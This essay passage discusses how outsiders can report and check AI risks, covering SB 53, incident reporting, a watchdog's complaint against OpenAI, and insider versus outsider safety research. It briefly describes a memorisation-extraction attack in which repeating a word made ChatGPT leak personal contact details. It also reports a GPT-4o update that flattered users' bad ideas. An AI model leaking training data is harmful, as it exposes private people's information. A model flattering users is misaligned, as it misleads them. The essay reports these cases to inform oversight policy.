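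The third difference from software is that developers can't fix a model by rewriting a faulty line of code. Late in 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. A company can block that request, but the memorised text is still in the model and another request may extract it. Retraining the model may improve one kind of answer and make another worse. A disclosure deadline that works for software can therefore pass before anyone knows how to fix the problem.

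Because these flaws are a matter of frequency, drug regulators may be a better model than software companies for sorting the reports. A sudden increase in complaints that a chatbot has become too agreeable is informative if it follows an update, even though a single complaint proves nothing. In late April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, and within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The company later said that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the measurements looked good. The users were right and practice changed almost at once, but they had to complain on social media because no reporting channel was designed to detect patterns across reports.

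Serious incidents need something closer to an accident investigation. METR wants companies to log every case of agents misbehaving and let independent researchers examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and lets members of the public report them too. The office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Unlike NASA's scheme for pilots, California's system gives developers no immunity for reporting, so it is likely to collect fewer admissions of near misses.

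### Complaints under California's law

SB 53 also gives outsiders some leverage over developers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog with no access to a company's computers can compare the company's published promises with what the company says about a new model.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as a high risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that the framework required any model at that level to have extra safeguards against acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could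 also work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that this one could.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law, and a person who complains has no right to an answer. The dispute was over what a document meant, so even a clear win for the Midas Project would have shown that OpenAI broke a promise, not that the model was dangerous. A company can reduce the risk of breaking a promise by promising less, although it must publish its reasons when it changes its framework.

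California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The case came after an actual break-in, just as the limits on Boeing's production came after a door panel went missing, so it isn't good evidence that a watchdog's reading of the documents is enough to make the state act.

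Critics of AI companies can also face legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, a group that was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind the groups. Both the Midas Project and Encode denied that he was. A safe harbour for testing models would not have helped them, because neither was subpoenaed for testing models.

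### Whether outsiders still matter

Some people in AI safety doubt that working outside AI companies is worth it. One writer guessed in 2026 that insiders are between 3 and 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company's models. Insiders know which safety methods the company already uses and have unpublished results on how well they work. They also have far more computing power and permission to change how the company trains its models. On this argument, anyone who wants to make a responsible company's models safer should get a job there.

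The range is wide because it is a guess, as the writer admits, but the direction is probably right and the gap is probably growing. The companies' employees use models that nobody else can. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Even a much smaller advantage would make it harder for an outsider to keep up on any task that AI can do.

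However, research from outside can help every developer at once. If five companies adopt an outsider's method, it does five times as much good as one that stays inside a single company. That would outweigh a threefold productivity advantage for insiders, but not a hundredfold one. Companies also publish a good deal of their own safety research, which makes the outsider's advantage smaller.

The same writer thinks outsiders matter most when a company is careless. Such a company might have ten to thirty employees who take catastrophic risks seriously and control about 3 per cent of its computing power. These employees would be too busy to invent new safety methods, so outsiders could use open-weight models to develop methods that need little staff time or computing power. If a company has no such employees, the writer thinks outsiders could do little to make its models safer, except perhaps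 by persuading governments to act.

A better reason for staying outside is that some work loses its value when an insider does it. Anthropic's employees could have calculated the speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in their own report, but they had told the public only that it was below two. They also own shares in the company, work alongside the people whose models they judge, and may have joined because they were already optimistic. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. A government deciding whether to allow a new model is unlikely to rely on the developer's word, however productive the developer's staff are.

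METR's arrangement with Anthropic is meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. METR's staff can see much of what employees see without being paid by the company. But Anthropic can withdraw that access, and an evaluator who loses it has much less to publish about the company, which can put pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms. A legal right of entry, like an air accident investigator's, would remove that pressure. It would help very few people, though, since an amateur who notices a chatbot behaving oddly at home needs only an account that stays open and someone at the company who reads the report.
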